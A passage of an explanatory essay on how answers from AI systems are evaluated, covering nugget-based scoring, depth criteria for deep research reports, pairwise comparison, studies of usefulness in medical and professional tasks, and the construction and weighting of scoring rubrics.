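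However, scores from different matching models aren't comparable. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. On one set of nuggets, it found full support in 27.2% of cases, while the assessors found it in 35.6%. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the following year's track, in which GPT-4.1 did the matching and was more generous than the assessors. All 20 submissions that assessors also matched by hand scored higher with GPT-4.1, by about 9 percentage points on average. The submission that ranked first by hand scored 39% with the assessors and 48% with GPT-4.1.

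The 2025 questions were also broader. One asked about pay, inclusion, culture and business in sport, and then about equipment, training and mindset. The organizers split each question into subtopics and counted a subtopic as covered if the answer fully supported at least one of its nuggets. According to the assessors' matching, the best submission covered 70% of the subtopics but only 39% of the vital nuggets.

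### Criteria for depth

A nugget is a single fact by design, so a list of nuggets leaves out the connections between them. The following text would earn full marks on the sea ice list: "The sea level rises by a tiny amount. Floating ice displaces its own weight of sea water. Fresh meltwater takes up slightly more room than the salt water it displaced. Ice on land raises the level more." But a pupil would have to work out how the second and third sentences explain the first.

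Developers most need to score depth in the long reports of deep research systems, which search the web on their own and write up what they find. *DREAM* (2026) sorts the criteria that existing benchmarks use for these reports into four groups: presentation, task compliance, source quality and analytical depth. It defines a report as analytically deep if its reasoning is coherent and goes beyond collecting facts.

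Most depth criteria mention explanation. DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, has a model grade each report against a good reference report on four dimensions. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) summarizes one of these, comprehensiveness, as covering the key areas of a topic without omitting important parts, and another, insight or depth, as analysing causes, impacts and trends. *DR³-Eval* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10 and tells the grader to be harsh. A report that "just lists facts" gets a 1 or 2, and one that covers the main points without much nuance gets a 6. The grader should almost never give a 10, which requires groundbreaking insights.

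Synthesis means combining findings to show something that none of them shows alone. ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of 101 realistic requests described in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), includes synthesis among its 2,593 expert-written criteria. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional tasks, has a related dimension for the logical connections between evidence and conclusions, separate from coverage of the requested information.

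Specificity is easier to check, since a grader can see whether a report gives a figure or names the group the figure applies to. Perhaps for that reason, graders usually assess it with criteria for individual facts. Neither DeepResearch Bench nor LifeSearch scores balance between opposing views as a separate dimension. Graders can still assess it with a criterion written for a particular question, such as whether the report gives the strongest argument on each side.

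It is easy to check whether an answer states its uncertainty if a general statement is enough. For example, one of the 46 criteria in *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, is whether a report specifies its scope and limitations. But a report can have a paragraph of limitations and still overstate its findings everywhere else. The qualifications a reader depends on are often single words, such as "almost" in answer A, which would be wrong without it.

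Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, shows how hard it is to grade whether an answer preserves qualifiers such as "many". Two models answered three-part questions from reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Once Mohammadi told them to use only the material, they rarely invented facts, but they still overstated its claims. For instance, when the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model answered with an unqualified "no". One grading model found overstatements or other unsupported additions in 2% of the covered parts of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, while a stronger grading model found them in 17% of the same parts. Mohammadi's own labels weren't fully reliable either, because some of the supposed exaggerations turned out on rereading to be fair paraphrases.

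### Comparing reports in pairs

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, treat depth as something a grader can judge only by comparison. Their benchmark has 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and 360 reports by nine deep research systems. Models drafted its 1,099 criteria, mostly from those of earlier benchmarks, and people then selected and revised them. Every criterion belongs to one task. Some apply to one report at a time, with a score from 1 to 5, and the others to a pair of reports:

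| Dimension | What it covers | Criteria for single reports | Criteria for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Meeting the request, including required coverage | 669 | 0 |
| Evidence | Quality of sources and support for claims | 106 | 38 |
| Reasoning | Depth of analysis, stated assumptions, valid inferences | 0 | 98 |
| Synthesis | Combining findings and their value for the task | 0 | 67 |
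| Readability | Organization, clarity, efficient reading | 1 | 120 |

Completeness falls mostly under responsiveness, which a grader checks one report at a time. For every reasoning and synthesis criterion, the grader compares two reports. One task, for example, is to assess the market of elderly consumers in Japan up to 2050. One report estimates total demand and shows how far the estimate depends on its assumptions about income. Another divides older people into groups, such as active retirees and those who need care at home, and examines the business opportunities in each. Both can meet every requirement of the task. To decide which analysis contributes more, a grader must weigh what each one establishes, and a checklist written for one would be unfair to the other.

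For each comparison, the grading model (GPT-5.5) uses a map that links each report's claims and conclusions to the passages they are based on. If an important claim looks doubtful, a second model checks it against outside sources. The grader then compares the reports twice, with their order swapped the second time, and each time chooses one of five verdicts, from clearly worse to clearly better. A statistical model converts the verdicts into a score from 0 to 100 for each report, based on how well the report is expected to do against the other eight on the same task.

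In a blind test, people compared 80 pairs of reports and chose the better report in each pair or called a tie. The evaluator's verdicts matched theirs on 69 pairs, or 86%, more than any other method Wu and colleagues tried. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

Wu and colleagues also ran a test that is more informative about depth. They took 119 report revisions whose effect on quality people had confirmed, and tested whether the evaluator noticed the change. On a measure that averages performance over the possible outcomes (better, worse or no different), the evaluator achieved 64.2%, while scoring each report separately achieved 37.8%. Random guessing would achieve about a third. Graders evidently miss many changes when they see one report at a time. But CompareDR's evaluator also has the maps and the fact checks, so comparing reports in pairs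 may not explain the whole difference.

Even so, 64.2% leaves many errors. The scores for reasoning and synthesis are also relative, so if all nine reports on a task were shallow, the least shallow would still score well. Depth, as measured by reasoning and synthesis together, makes up only 20% of the total, compared with 30% each for responsiveness and evidence. Responsiveness may soon stop separating the best systems, since GPT-6 in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode already scores 93 on it.

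### Do depth criteria reward insight or more points?

The simplest way to include depth in a score is to add the expected explanations to the list of points. In DeepResearch Bench II, the successor to DeepResearch Bench, a report meets a criterion only if it contains the required fact or inference. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which has 21,400 questions with seven or eight criteria each, some of which concern the depth of discussion.

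In the sea ice example, this approach would add a fourth vital nugget, that fresh water is less dense than salt water. B doesn't mention density, so its score would fall from 1 to 0.77. C has all the vital nuggets and would get a larger allowance, so its score would rise from 0.81 to 0.86, putting it ahead of B. This change is defensible, because density is the reason the meltwater takes up more room. But C would earn the same credit if the remark about density appeared next to its mention of polar bears, far from anything the remark explains.

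*DRBench Pro* (2026) partly solves this. Its criteria come from a tree of connected pieces of knowledge, and each criterion represents a link in the tree rather than an isolated fact. The scores for the links add up to one score for breadth and another for depth. A report therefore has to get the tree's connections right, but it gets no credit for finding an unexpected connection outside the tree, which is what most people mean by insight.

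Benchmark designers have reason to prefer criteria based on expected points, since graders can apply them consistently. LifeSearch's guidelines put objective criteria first and allow subjective preferences only in optional ones. Human graders can usually recognize a good idea that isn't on a list, but they have more trouble writing a criterion for it in advance. One way around this is to learn from experts' choices between whole reports, as Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*.

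A single overall grade for depth leaves room for unexpected ideas, but it can easily end up measuring completeness too. On DR³-Eval's depth scale, a report can get a 3 for missing most key factors and a 5 for missing many important aspects, so covering more of them raises the score even if the reasoning stays the same. *DeepResearch RewardBench* gives an example comparing two reports on how the world's wealthiest governments invest. It presents depth as the better report's most pronounced advantage, with a lead of 7.1 points, but by its own figures the lead on comprehensiveness was larger, at 8.3 points. That report may have been better in both respects, so this one pair can't show whether the grader distinguished depth from completeness.

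*Don't Stop Early* (2026) separates the two by measuring depth only where an answer exists. Its graders first check how many of 124 questions a business report covers, and then what proportion of the answers are detailed enough to act on. A report that adds ten shallow answers improves its coverage but lowers its depth score. (Whether a reader can act on an answer is strictly a matter of usefulness, but the same arithmetic would work with a criterion for explanation.)

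Experts seem to want more than the expected points. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) combines yes-or-no checks written for each task with an expert's ratings on five broader criteria. The checks were only the second-best predictor of whether the work was accepted, but they predicted it well enough to keep half the weight in the total score. A consultant who leaves out required content therefore can't expect to make up for it with clever analysis.

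A depth criterion could be tested directly by removing the reasoning that connects the facts in a report while keeping every fact. If the score stayed the same, the criterion would be measuring how many points the report makes rather than its depth. *RubricAtlas* (2026) ran a similar test for completeness by deleting analyses from reports, and the results supported its measure of which analyses a report contains. It doesn't yet include the validity of a report's arguments in a combined score, because the general rules it tested for judging arguments need further validation.

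## Measuring usefulness

A report can cover every expected point, connect the points well, and still not help the person who requested it. Usefulness depends on the reader, so measuring it takes evidence from outside the text. Researchers can ask readers whether an answer helped, ask professionals which of two pieces of work they prefer, or test whether people do better with the answer than without it. The last method gives the strongest evidence and costs the most.

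For the sea ice question, a researcher could ask pupils which of the three answers they found helpful, or ask teachers which one they would hand out in class. The researcher could also test usefulness by giving each pupil one answer, or none, and then setting a new problem: does the water level rise when an ordinary ice cube melts in a glass of very salty water? It does, and a pupil who has understood B can work that out. C contains the same explanation but adds that the level in a glass of water stays practically the same, and a hurried pupil may apply that to the salty glass. Pupils could therefore like C best but do worse on the new problem after reading it.

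### Asking readers

For their survey of 191 caregivers in the United States, Huang and colleagues started with more than 20 dimensions that earlier researchers and medical experts had proposed for judging medical chatbots. They dropped those that a layperson can't judge, such as how harmful an answer might be, and merged those that overlapped, which left eight. GPT-4o then answered 40 questions about children's infections in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver read two answers to each of three questions and rated every answer from 1 to 5 on the eight dimensions and on overall satisfaction.

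A statistical model estimated how strongly each rating was linked to overall satisfaction when the other seven stayed the same:

| Dimension | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95–3.27 |
| Thoroughness (detail and depth) | 2.15 | 1.69–2.73 |
| Accuracy, as perceived | 1.81 | 1.38–2.36 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43–2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19–1.94 |
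| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 | 1.27–1.72 |
| Clarity | 1.45 | 1.14–1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth) | 1.05 | 0.82–1.33 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no link. Suppose a caregiver has an even chance of rating an answer 4 or higher for satisfaction. Rating the answer one point higher for usefulness would raise that chance to about 72%, while rating it one point higher for comprehensiveness would raise it to 51%.

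Usefulness ranking first is less informative than it seems, because the same person rated usefulness and satisfaction within minutes, and of the eight dimensions usefulness is probably the closest in meaning to satisfaction. Its interval also overlaps with that of thoroughness. Huang and colleagues point out that thoroughness could have absorbed some of the effect of comprehensiveness, so the result for comprehensiveness may partly reflect how similar those two ideas are. The accuracy rating measures only how correct an answer seemed to people who mostly had no way to check it.

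The caregivers' written comments show more clearly what the experts' lists left out. Of 415 negative comments, 120 complained that an answer was too long and 116 that it lacked detail. These complaints are compatible because the caregivers who wanted more detail seldom wanted more text. They wanted to know what to do next, which symptoms to watch for, where the information came from, and why a recommendation made sense. An answer can score well for breadth and depth without containing any of these, so Huang and colleagues propose a new dimension for how efficiently an answer gives readers what they need to make a decision.

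The lists also cover one answer at a time, but some caregivers wanted a short first answer and the chance to ask for more. And the lists set no limit on how warm an answer should be. In the comments, 77 caregivers' remarks were about an answer being too cold, and 37 were about one being too emotional or familiar. Eighteen participants wanted no empathy from a machine, some because it made them doubt the medical information.

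None of the caregivers had to act on what they read. One worried that an answer's vague guidance could lead a parent to keep a child at home who needed emergency care. A survey can't show how often such delays would happen.

### Asking professionals to choose

Professionals can notice faults in work that a layperson would miss. OpenAI relies on their judgment in GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the example of a task about the profit and loss of a music tour. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

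Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work on 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Graders received the request, any files that came with it, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded every attempt. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with the human professional's, so a model that tied every time would score 100%. The public leaderboard also gives a separate figure for wins, according to Epoch AI, which republishes the scores.

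The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the file names but left the content and style unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognized a model might have favoured it or marked it down.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original comparison, with wins or ties in 47.6% of cases. Scores then rose quickly, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. Such figures can be compared only if the judges are comparable. *Joules-to-GDP* uses a model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) to judge answers to the same tasks, so its win rate doesn't measure what professionals would choose.

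A single verdict is not very reliable, because two experts agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings. The losses also varied in severity. The reviewers' most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but worse than the human version. In about 29% of ratings they judged it unfit for use, including roughly 3% for errors that would be catastrophic in practice, such as a wrong diagnosis.

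Appearance may also have influenced the graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests this as one reason Claude won more often with slides, spreadsheets and PDFs than with plain text. The pattern alone is weak evidence, since tasks that call for slides differ from tasks that call for text. Stronger evidence comes from Patwardhan and colleagues, who told GPT-5 to check its layout, verify its work and avoid wordiness. Its win rate rose by five percentage points, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The instructions covered more than appearance, so the gain can't be attributed to appearance alone. Still, clients have good reason to prefer a document without black squares.

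An employer might reject a model's work even if it beat a professional's version in a comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the models' professional outputs as matching industry standards. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for employees. The kind of task may explain part of the difference. GDPval gives the model all the necessary context in the request and leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with colleagues. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find the data.

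### From a preference to time saved

A preference also says little about how much work a model saves, which is something the astronomers in Hyk and colleagues' interviews cared about too. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the saving from their averages. Suppose a professional has the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's own time

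Here w is the model's win rate. A professional needs 404 minutes for the average task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and has a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produces its version 90 times faster than the professional, but the professional finishes only 1.12 times faster with this routine than alone. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the routine takes longer than working alone.

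This estimate comes from a calculation, not from timing professionals as they followed the routine. It probably underestimates the saving in one respect, because a person can often repair an acceptable draft without starting again. But it ignores the harm from a catastrophic error that the reviewer misses. Researchers would have to observe professionals working with and without the model to find out whether it saves them time.

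### Testing what people do with an answer

In a study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Mahdi and colleagues ran such a comparison for medical decisions. They first gave GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3 written scenarios covering ten medical conditions, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. On their own, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care, just over 56% of the time.

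The researchers then randomly assigned almost 1,300 volunteers either to consult one of these models about the scenarios or to use some other method. Volunteers with a chatbot identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. Those without a chatbot, most of whom used a search engine, identified the condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant advantage.

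Since the models and scenarios were the same, a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the drop from 95% to 35%. Mahdi attributes it mainly to how people and chatbots communicated. People tended to give information bit by bit, and partial or irrelevant details easily misled the models. One scenario involved a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One volunteer told GPT-4o that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and it correctly advised seeking help at once. Another volunteer mentioned the same stiff neck and sensitivity to light but called the headache "terrible". GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

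The volunteers described someone else's symptoms from a script. Real patients may describe their own better, or worse if they are in pain. The models also date from 2024. A newer chatbot might ask whether the headache came on suddenly, but a higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show that it does.

Some physicians think such results make chatbots look worse than they are. Robert Wachter calls chatbots' advice "substantially better than nothing" in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The Oxford study doesn't contradict him, because most people in its comparison group had a search engine rather than no help. Adam Rodman, a hospital physician who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, advises against using chatbots to judge emergencies but recommends them before or after a doctor's appointment.

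Between November 2025 and May 2026, Google researchers tested a chatbot for helping people prepare for medical visits. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 866 conversations with 802 adults who used Google's health app. Some participants talked to a chatbot with minimal instructions. The rest used an agent that ran on the same model but followed a plan: ask about the patient's situation, explain what to expect at the visit, answer health questions, suggest what to ask the doctor, and write a summary.

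Among participants who completed the survey afterwards, 73.8% of those with the structured agent felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the others, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%. One version of the agent gave shorter replies than the other, but Tan and colleagues combined their results because they were so similar. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design judged 67.2% of the structured conversations comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the others.

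Everyone in this trial had a chatbot, so the results show that its instructions matter, not that a chatbot is better than none. Tan and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, but their main outcome is still a reader's rating. Feeling prepared has some value for a nervous patient, but it isn't the same as having a better appointment. In a survey two weeks later, only 59 respondents had seen a doctor. Of these, 71.7% in the structured group and 69.2% in the other group had raised the topics they had prepared. The sample was too small to detect or rule out a moderate benefit.

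Researchers can also measure how access to a chatbot affects patients' medical care. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment, run in June and early July 2025, that randomly divided 179 physicians into two groups. Some patients visiting the 117 physicians in one group got access to a medical chatbot, while no patients of the other 62 did. The outcomes include prescriptions and patients' use of outpatient care months later. Comparing patients without access across the two groups can show whether doctors who see chatbot users start to treat their other patients differently. Someone still has to judge whether a change is an improvement, since a drop in prescriptions, for example, is good only if the patients didn't need the missing ones.

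### Liking an answer without being helped by it

Readers can prefer an answer because it tells them what they expected to hear. Raghunath, Thies and Jain tested this in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026). They ran the study in India, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics and injections that medical guidelines advise against. On a campus in Bangalore, they showed 100 adults pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis, but only one followed the guidelines, for example by recommending rest, fluids and, if necessary, paracetamol for the cold. The other overprescribed, recommending antibiotics for the cold, an unsuitable drug for the toddler and an injection for the headache.

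When asked whose advice they would accept, 54% of participants chose the overprescribing chatbot in at least two of the three cases. That majority is too small to be statistically significant, but preferences differed clearly by education, with 72% of participants without a university degree preferring the overprescriber, compared with 36% of those with one. Several participants didn't consider advice to rest a treatment. Some also described the overprescriber as smarter, more human or more empathetic, although the conversations were practically identical apart from the advice. Their approval of the prescription seems to have led them to credit the chatbot with qualities it didn't have, which is a reason to be careful with separate ratings of an answer's warmth or credibility.

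Confidence can have a similar effect. Some participants trusted short, directive advice because their own doctors talk that way, and one found the correct chatbot less believable because it offered options. The caregivers who lost confidence in an answer because of a routine disclaimer reacted similarly. An evaluation based only on such reactions would reward a chatbot for hiding its uncertainty. It would probably reward flattery too, since confirming a patient's belief in antibiotics is close to flattery, although the Bangalore experiment didn't test praise or flattery directly.

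Conversely, an answer may be good and still not help. Some volunteers in the Oxford study received a correct diagnosis from the chatbot and ignored it. In other cases, the chatbot gave a reasonable reply to an incomplete description. A grader who saw only the description and the reply might have approved the reply, because the crucial detail was missing from both. Professionals who compare finished work can't detect this problem if the request already contains everything the model needs.

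Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of the patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. They conclude that neither satisfaction nor clinical quality can stand in for the other. The conclusion is sensible, but the lack of correlation doesn't prove that the two are independent. Only one clinician rated each conversation, and more than 90% of conversations received good safety ratings at every step, which left little variation for patients' ratings to correlate with. Patients and clinicians also agreed that the structured agent was better on average, so patients' ratings may help to choose between two chatbots even if they reveal little about a particular conversation.

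### Satisfaction as part of what users want

Satisfaction is part of what makes an answer useful, even though it can be a poor substitute for real help. Someone who asks about sea ice out of curiosity has no decision to get right, so satisfying them is most of what an answer needs to do. Parents of a sick child want reassurance as well as instructions. People also have to find advice acceptable before it can help them. One participant in Bangalore said that after using the guideline-following chatbot, they would have to see another doctor for "some real treatment".

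Raghunath and colleagues then tried to make the correct advice more acceptable. They showed another 100 people the overprescribing chatbot alongside one that gave the guideline treatment with a short explanation. For the cold, it explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and that a cold isn't one. This time 85% preferred the correct advice, and the share rose at both levels of education. The two groups were different people, all from one campus, and choosing between screenshots is easier than refusing a prescription when ill. Still, the change is large, and it came from adding a reason, which many caregivers had found lacking in short answers.

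Satisfaction is a poor measure of usefulness when readers can't recognize a mistake or when the mistake harms other people. Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold may be satisfied, even though overusing antibiotics makes infections harder to treat for everyone. In such cases, a developer needs to know both whether the advice is sound and whether people would follow it. In the first Bangalore experiment, a developer who considered only preference would have released the chatbot that prescribes antibiotics for colds. If the developer had instead considered only clinical correctness, they would have released a chatbot whose advice about half the participants rejected, without learning that a sentence of explanation could persuade most people.

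## How a scoring rubric is built

To build a scoring rubric, developers define the dimensions they want to measure, write criteria for what counts as good on each one, and set weights for how much each one matters. For medical advice, the dimensions might be soundness and acceptability to patients. Developers then try the rubric on real answers and revise these choices.

### One grade or several

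The quickest rubric has a rater grade the answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. Education researchers call this a holistic rubric, and they call one that grades each quality separately an analytic rubric. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes holistic grading as faster but less informative. If sea ice answers A and C both received an overall 3, only separate grades would show that A lacks an explanation while C buries a good one. But a rater who gives one overall grade can credit a good idea that nobody expected, or mark down an answer whose correct verdict comes too late to help.

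Separate grades can come from general scales or from question-specific criteria. A general scale uses the same wording for every question, so it can be written once and applied to new questions immediately. A conciseness scale, for example, might run from 1 (mostly filler) to 5 (nothing to cut). However, a general scale for completeness doesn't list the facts an answer needs, so raters have to know them already. A question-specific criterion such as "explains that floating ice displaces its own weight of water" supplies the fact, so a rater with no training in physics can check it. But someone who knows the subject must write a new list of criteria for every question, and an answer gets no credit for a good point that isn't on the list.

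### From dimensions to criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) describes the process in unusual detail. The benchmark has 1,100 law and finance questions, which 182 professionals based on their own work. Experts helped define seven dimensions for finance and eight for law. Both sets include practical utility and the handling of uncertainty, but only the law set includes procedural correctness. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria, each assigned to one dimension.

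Each dimension needs a definition that distinguishes it from similar ones. In their clinical benchmark, Zhao and colleagues separate applying evidence to an explicit question from spotting an unmentioned problem in a patient's laboratory report. Both could be called "clinical reasoning", but combining them into one dimension would have hidden that Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro ranked second of ten models on the explicit questions and seventh on the laboratory reports.

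Guides to writing criteria largely agree on a few rules. The examples here come from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026):

- A criterion should test one thing. "Identifies George Washington as the first US president and mentions his two terms" should become two criteria.
- It should have a yes-or-no answer on which most readers would agree. "The response must be accurate" is too vague.
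- It should contain everything the rater needs. "Mentions the capital of Canada" sends the rater off to look it up, so the criterion should name Ottawa.

Akyürek and colleagues add that criteria shouldn't overlap, so that an answer doesn't lose points twice for one mistake, and that together the criteria should cover everything in a perfect answer. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) makes one exception to the first rule, allowing two points to share a criterion if they would never sensibly appear apart.

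Criteria can also describe faults, and these carry negative points. One of Akyürek and colleagues' examples deducts points from an answer that discusses a section of the US tax code with no bearing on the question. A rubric for the sea ice question could combine four points to include and two faults to avoid:

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the effect on the sea level is tiny | +5 | yes | yes | yes |
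| Explains that floating ice displaces its own weight of water | +4 | no | yes | yes |
| Explains that fresh meltwater takes up slightly more room | +2 | no | yes | yes |
| Explains that ice on land has a different effect | +3 | no | yes | yes |
| Digresses | −3 | no | no | yes |
| Calls melting sea ice a main cause of sea-level rise | −8 | no | no | no |

Language models can draft rubric criteria in seconds, but the drafts are often worse than an expert's. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a benchmark in which replacing a model's criteria with expert ones made graders about 27% more accurate. In fields where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medicine or law, benchmark developers often don't use models to write the criteria at all.

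### Weights and the usual formula

Akyürek and colleagues had their experts assign each criterion to one of six levels before choosing its point value. Criteria an answer must meet to pass are worth 8 to 10 points, important ones 4 to 7, and optional ones 1 to 3. Faults have three matching negative levels, from −1 for a minor irrelevance to −10 for a severe error.

Most rubrics then use the same formula:

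score = points earned / all positive points, limited to the range 0 to 1

Deductions reduce the points an answer earns. In the sea ice rubric, the positive points add up to 14. Answer A earns 5 of them and scores 5/14, or 0.36. Answer B earns all 14 and scores 1. Answer C also meets all four positive criteria but loses 3 points for digressing, so it scores 11/14, or 0.79.

The lower limit raises negative scores to 0. An answer that only blamed rising seas on melting sea ice, for example, would score −8/14 without it. If a benchmark applies the limit to each answer, further errors don't lower the score once it has reached 0. Akyürek and colleagues apply the limit to a model's average instead, so negative scores on individual answers still count toward the average.

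Other weights change the gaps between the three answers:

| Change to the weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Every criterion counts 1 point, or −1 for a fault | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "Effect is tiny" earns 8 points | 0.47 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Digressing costs 1 point | 0.36 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Digressing costs 10 points | 0.36 | 1 | 0.29 |

B always scores 1 because it includes every point and has no faults. C scores lower than A only if the deduction for digressing is more than 9 points, the combined value of the three explanations that A leaves out. The deduction is also all or nothing, so if B had a single sentence about polar bears, a strict rater would take off the same 3 points that C loses for all its digressions.

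Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that also credits an answer for each fault it avoids. The size of the penalties is added to the total, which becomes 25 points here. A would score 16/25 (0.64) and C 22/25 (0.88). But an empty answer would score 11/25 (0.44), because it neither digresses nor blames sea ice. Akyürek and colleagues use an equivalent formula only to compare models within one dimension, where a question may have no positive criteria.

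Weighting criteria unequally seems worthwhile, although the exact weights may not matter much. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) used language models to compare criteria by importance, then weighted the more important ones more heavily by a fixed ratio. Any ratio of 2 or more gave better results than equal weights on four benchmarks, and raising it further made little difference.

A rubric can give essential criteria the most points each and still leave them with a small share of the total score. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a set of 65 research questions with 931 criteria. Core findings are worth 3 points each, supporting points 2 and optional details 1. Only 14% of the criteria are core findings, so they carry less than a quarter of the total weight. An answer that missed every core finding but met all the other criteria could score about 77%.

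Experts sometimes give more weight to less important criteria. Aich and colleagues tested 60 expert-written rubrics, half of them from OpenAI's GDPval tasks, by having a language model play five experts who voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could analyse, criteria with more votes tended to have less weight, though some of these mismatches may be the model's mistakes. They also found, in a result that depends less on the model's fine judgment, that an answer could fail the essential criterion with the least weight and still keep 95% of the points on average. This is hard to avoid in long rubrics, because each criterion's share of the points shrinks as the list grows.

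Developers can check whether a result depends on the rubric's weights by recalculating it with different ones. *ReFigBench* (2026) does this for a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. It gives 25 of 100 points for editability and the rest for qualities such as accurate text. With the model MiniMax-M3, a specialized method appeared no better or worse than a direct one because the default weight for editability was almost exactly where the advantage switches between them. With GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex, the specialized method stayed ahead until editability made up nearly half the rubric.

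### Trying it on real answers

Using a rubric can reveal criteria that need rewording. The government page mentioned earlier says that melting sea ice doesn't raise the sea level. One rater might accept this as saying that the effect is tiny, and another might not, so the rubric's writers should decide whether it counts and reword the criterion accordingly. "Digresses" should also be reworded, because raters could disagree about whether the ice cube in C is a digression. "Spends two or more sentences on matters that don't help to answer the question" would be easier to apply, and C would still lose its 3 points.

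*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* suggests that a model should fail about half the criteria. A criterion that every answer meets doesn't help compare them. The advice fits ordinary criteria better than warnings about dangerous errors, which should rarely apply but still belong in the rubric.

In PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each question and its criteria. An independent expert then marked each criterion as valid or not, and the experts agreed on 93.9% of them. This kind of check is good at catching wrong criteria, but a reviewer going through a list item by item can easily overlook missing ones.

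Zhao and colleagues made revision part of the writing process, which involved fourteen clinicians. Each criterion that made a medical claim had to cite a passage from a guideline, textbook or similar source. An AI system compared the criteria with about 40,000 such documents and flagged criteria whose evidence was insufficient or didn't apply to the patient. The physicians revised and resubmitted these criteria until they passed. They also matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, so that a finding "suggestive of" a disease didn't become "diagnostic of" it.

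In the first results, models averaged 0.37 for applying the right rule to a patient but 0.17 for identifying the evidence behind it. To earn points for evidence, an answer had to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice, but they acknowledge that the low score partly reflects whether a model cites sources without being asked.

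Asking a language model to review the rubric is not a good substitute for such trials. Aich and colleagues damaged the 60 rubrics in eight ways, such as by merging criteria or making their wording subjective, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect, if any. It answered correctly for 56.7% of the rubrics and recognized only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound.

### Averages and vetoes

When a rubric adds up points, strengths can make up for errors. Suppose an answer explains displacement, meltwater and land ice correctly but calls melting sea ice a main cause of sea-level rise. With the 8-point penalty, it scores 1/14, or 0.07. With a 3-point penalty, it would score 6/14, or 0.43, and beat answer A, which is short but correct.

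Averaging scores across dimensions can hide a serious failure in one of them. If a cancer patient asks a chatbot about fasting during treatment, raters might give one reply 5 out of 5 for clarity, 5 for warmth, 4 for usefulness and 1 for safety, for an average of 3.75. A plainer but safer reply with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 5 would average 3.5 and rank below the dangerous one.

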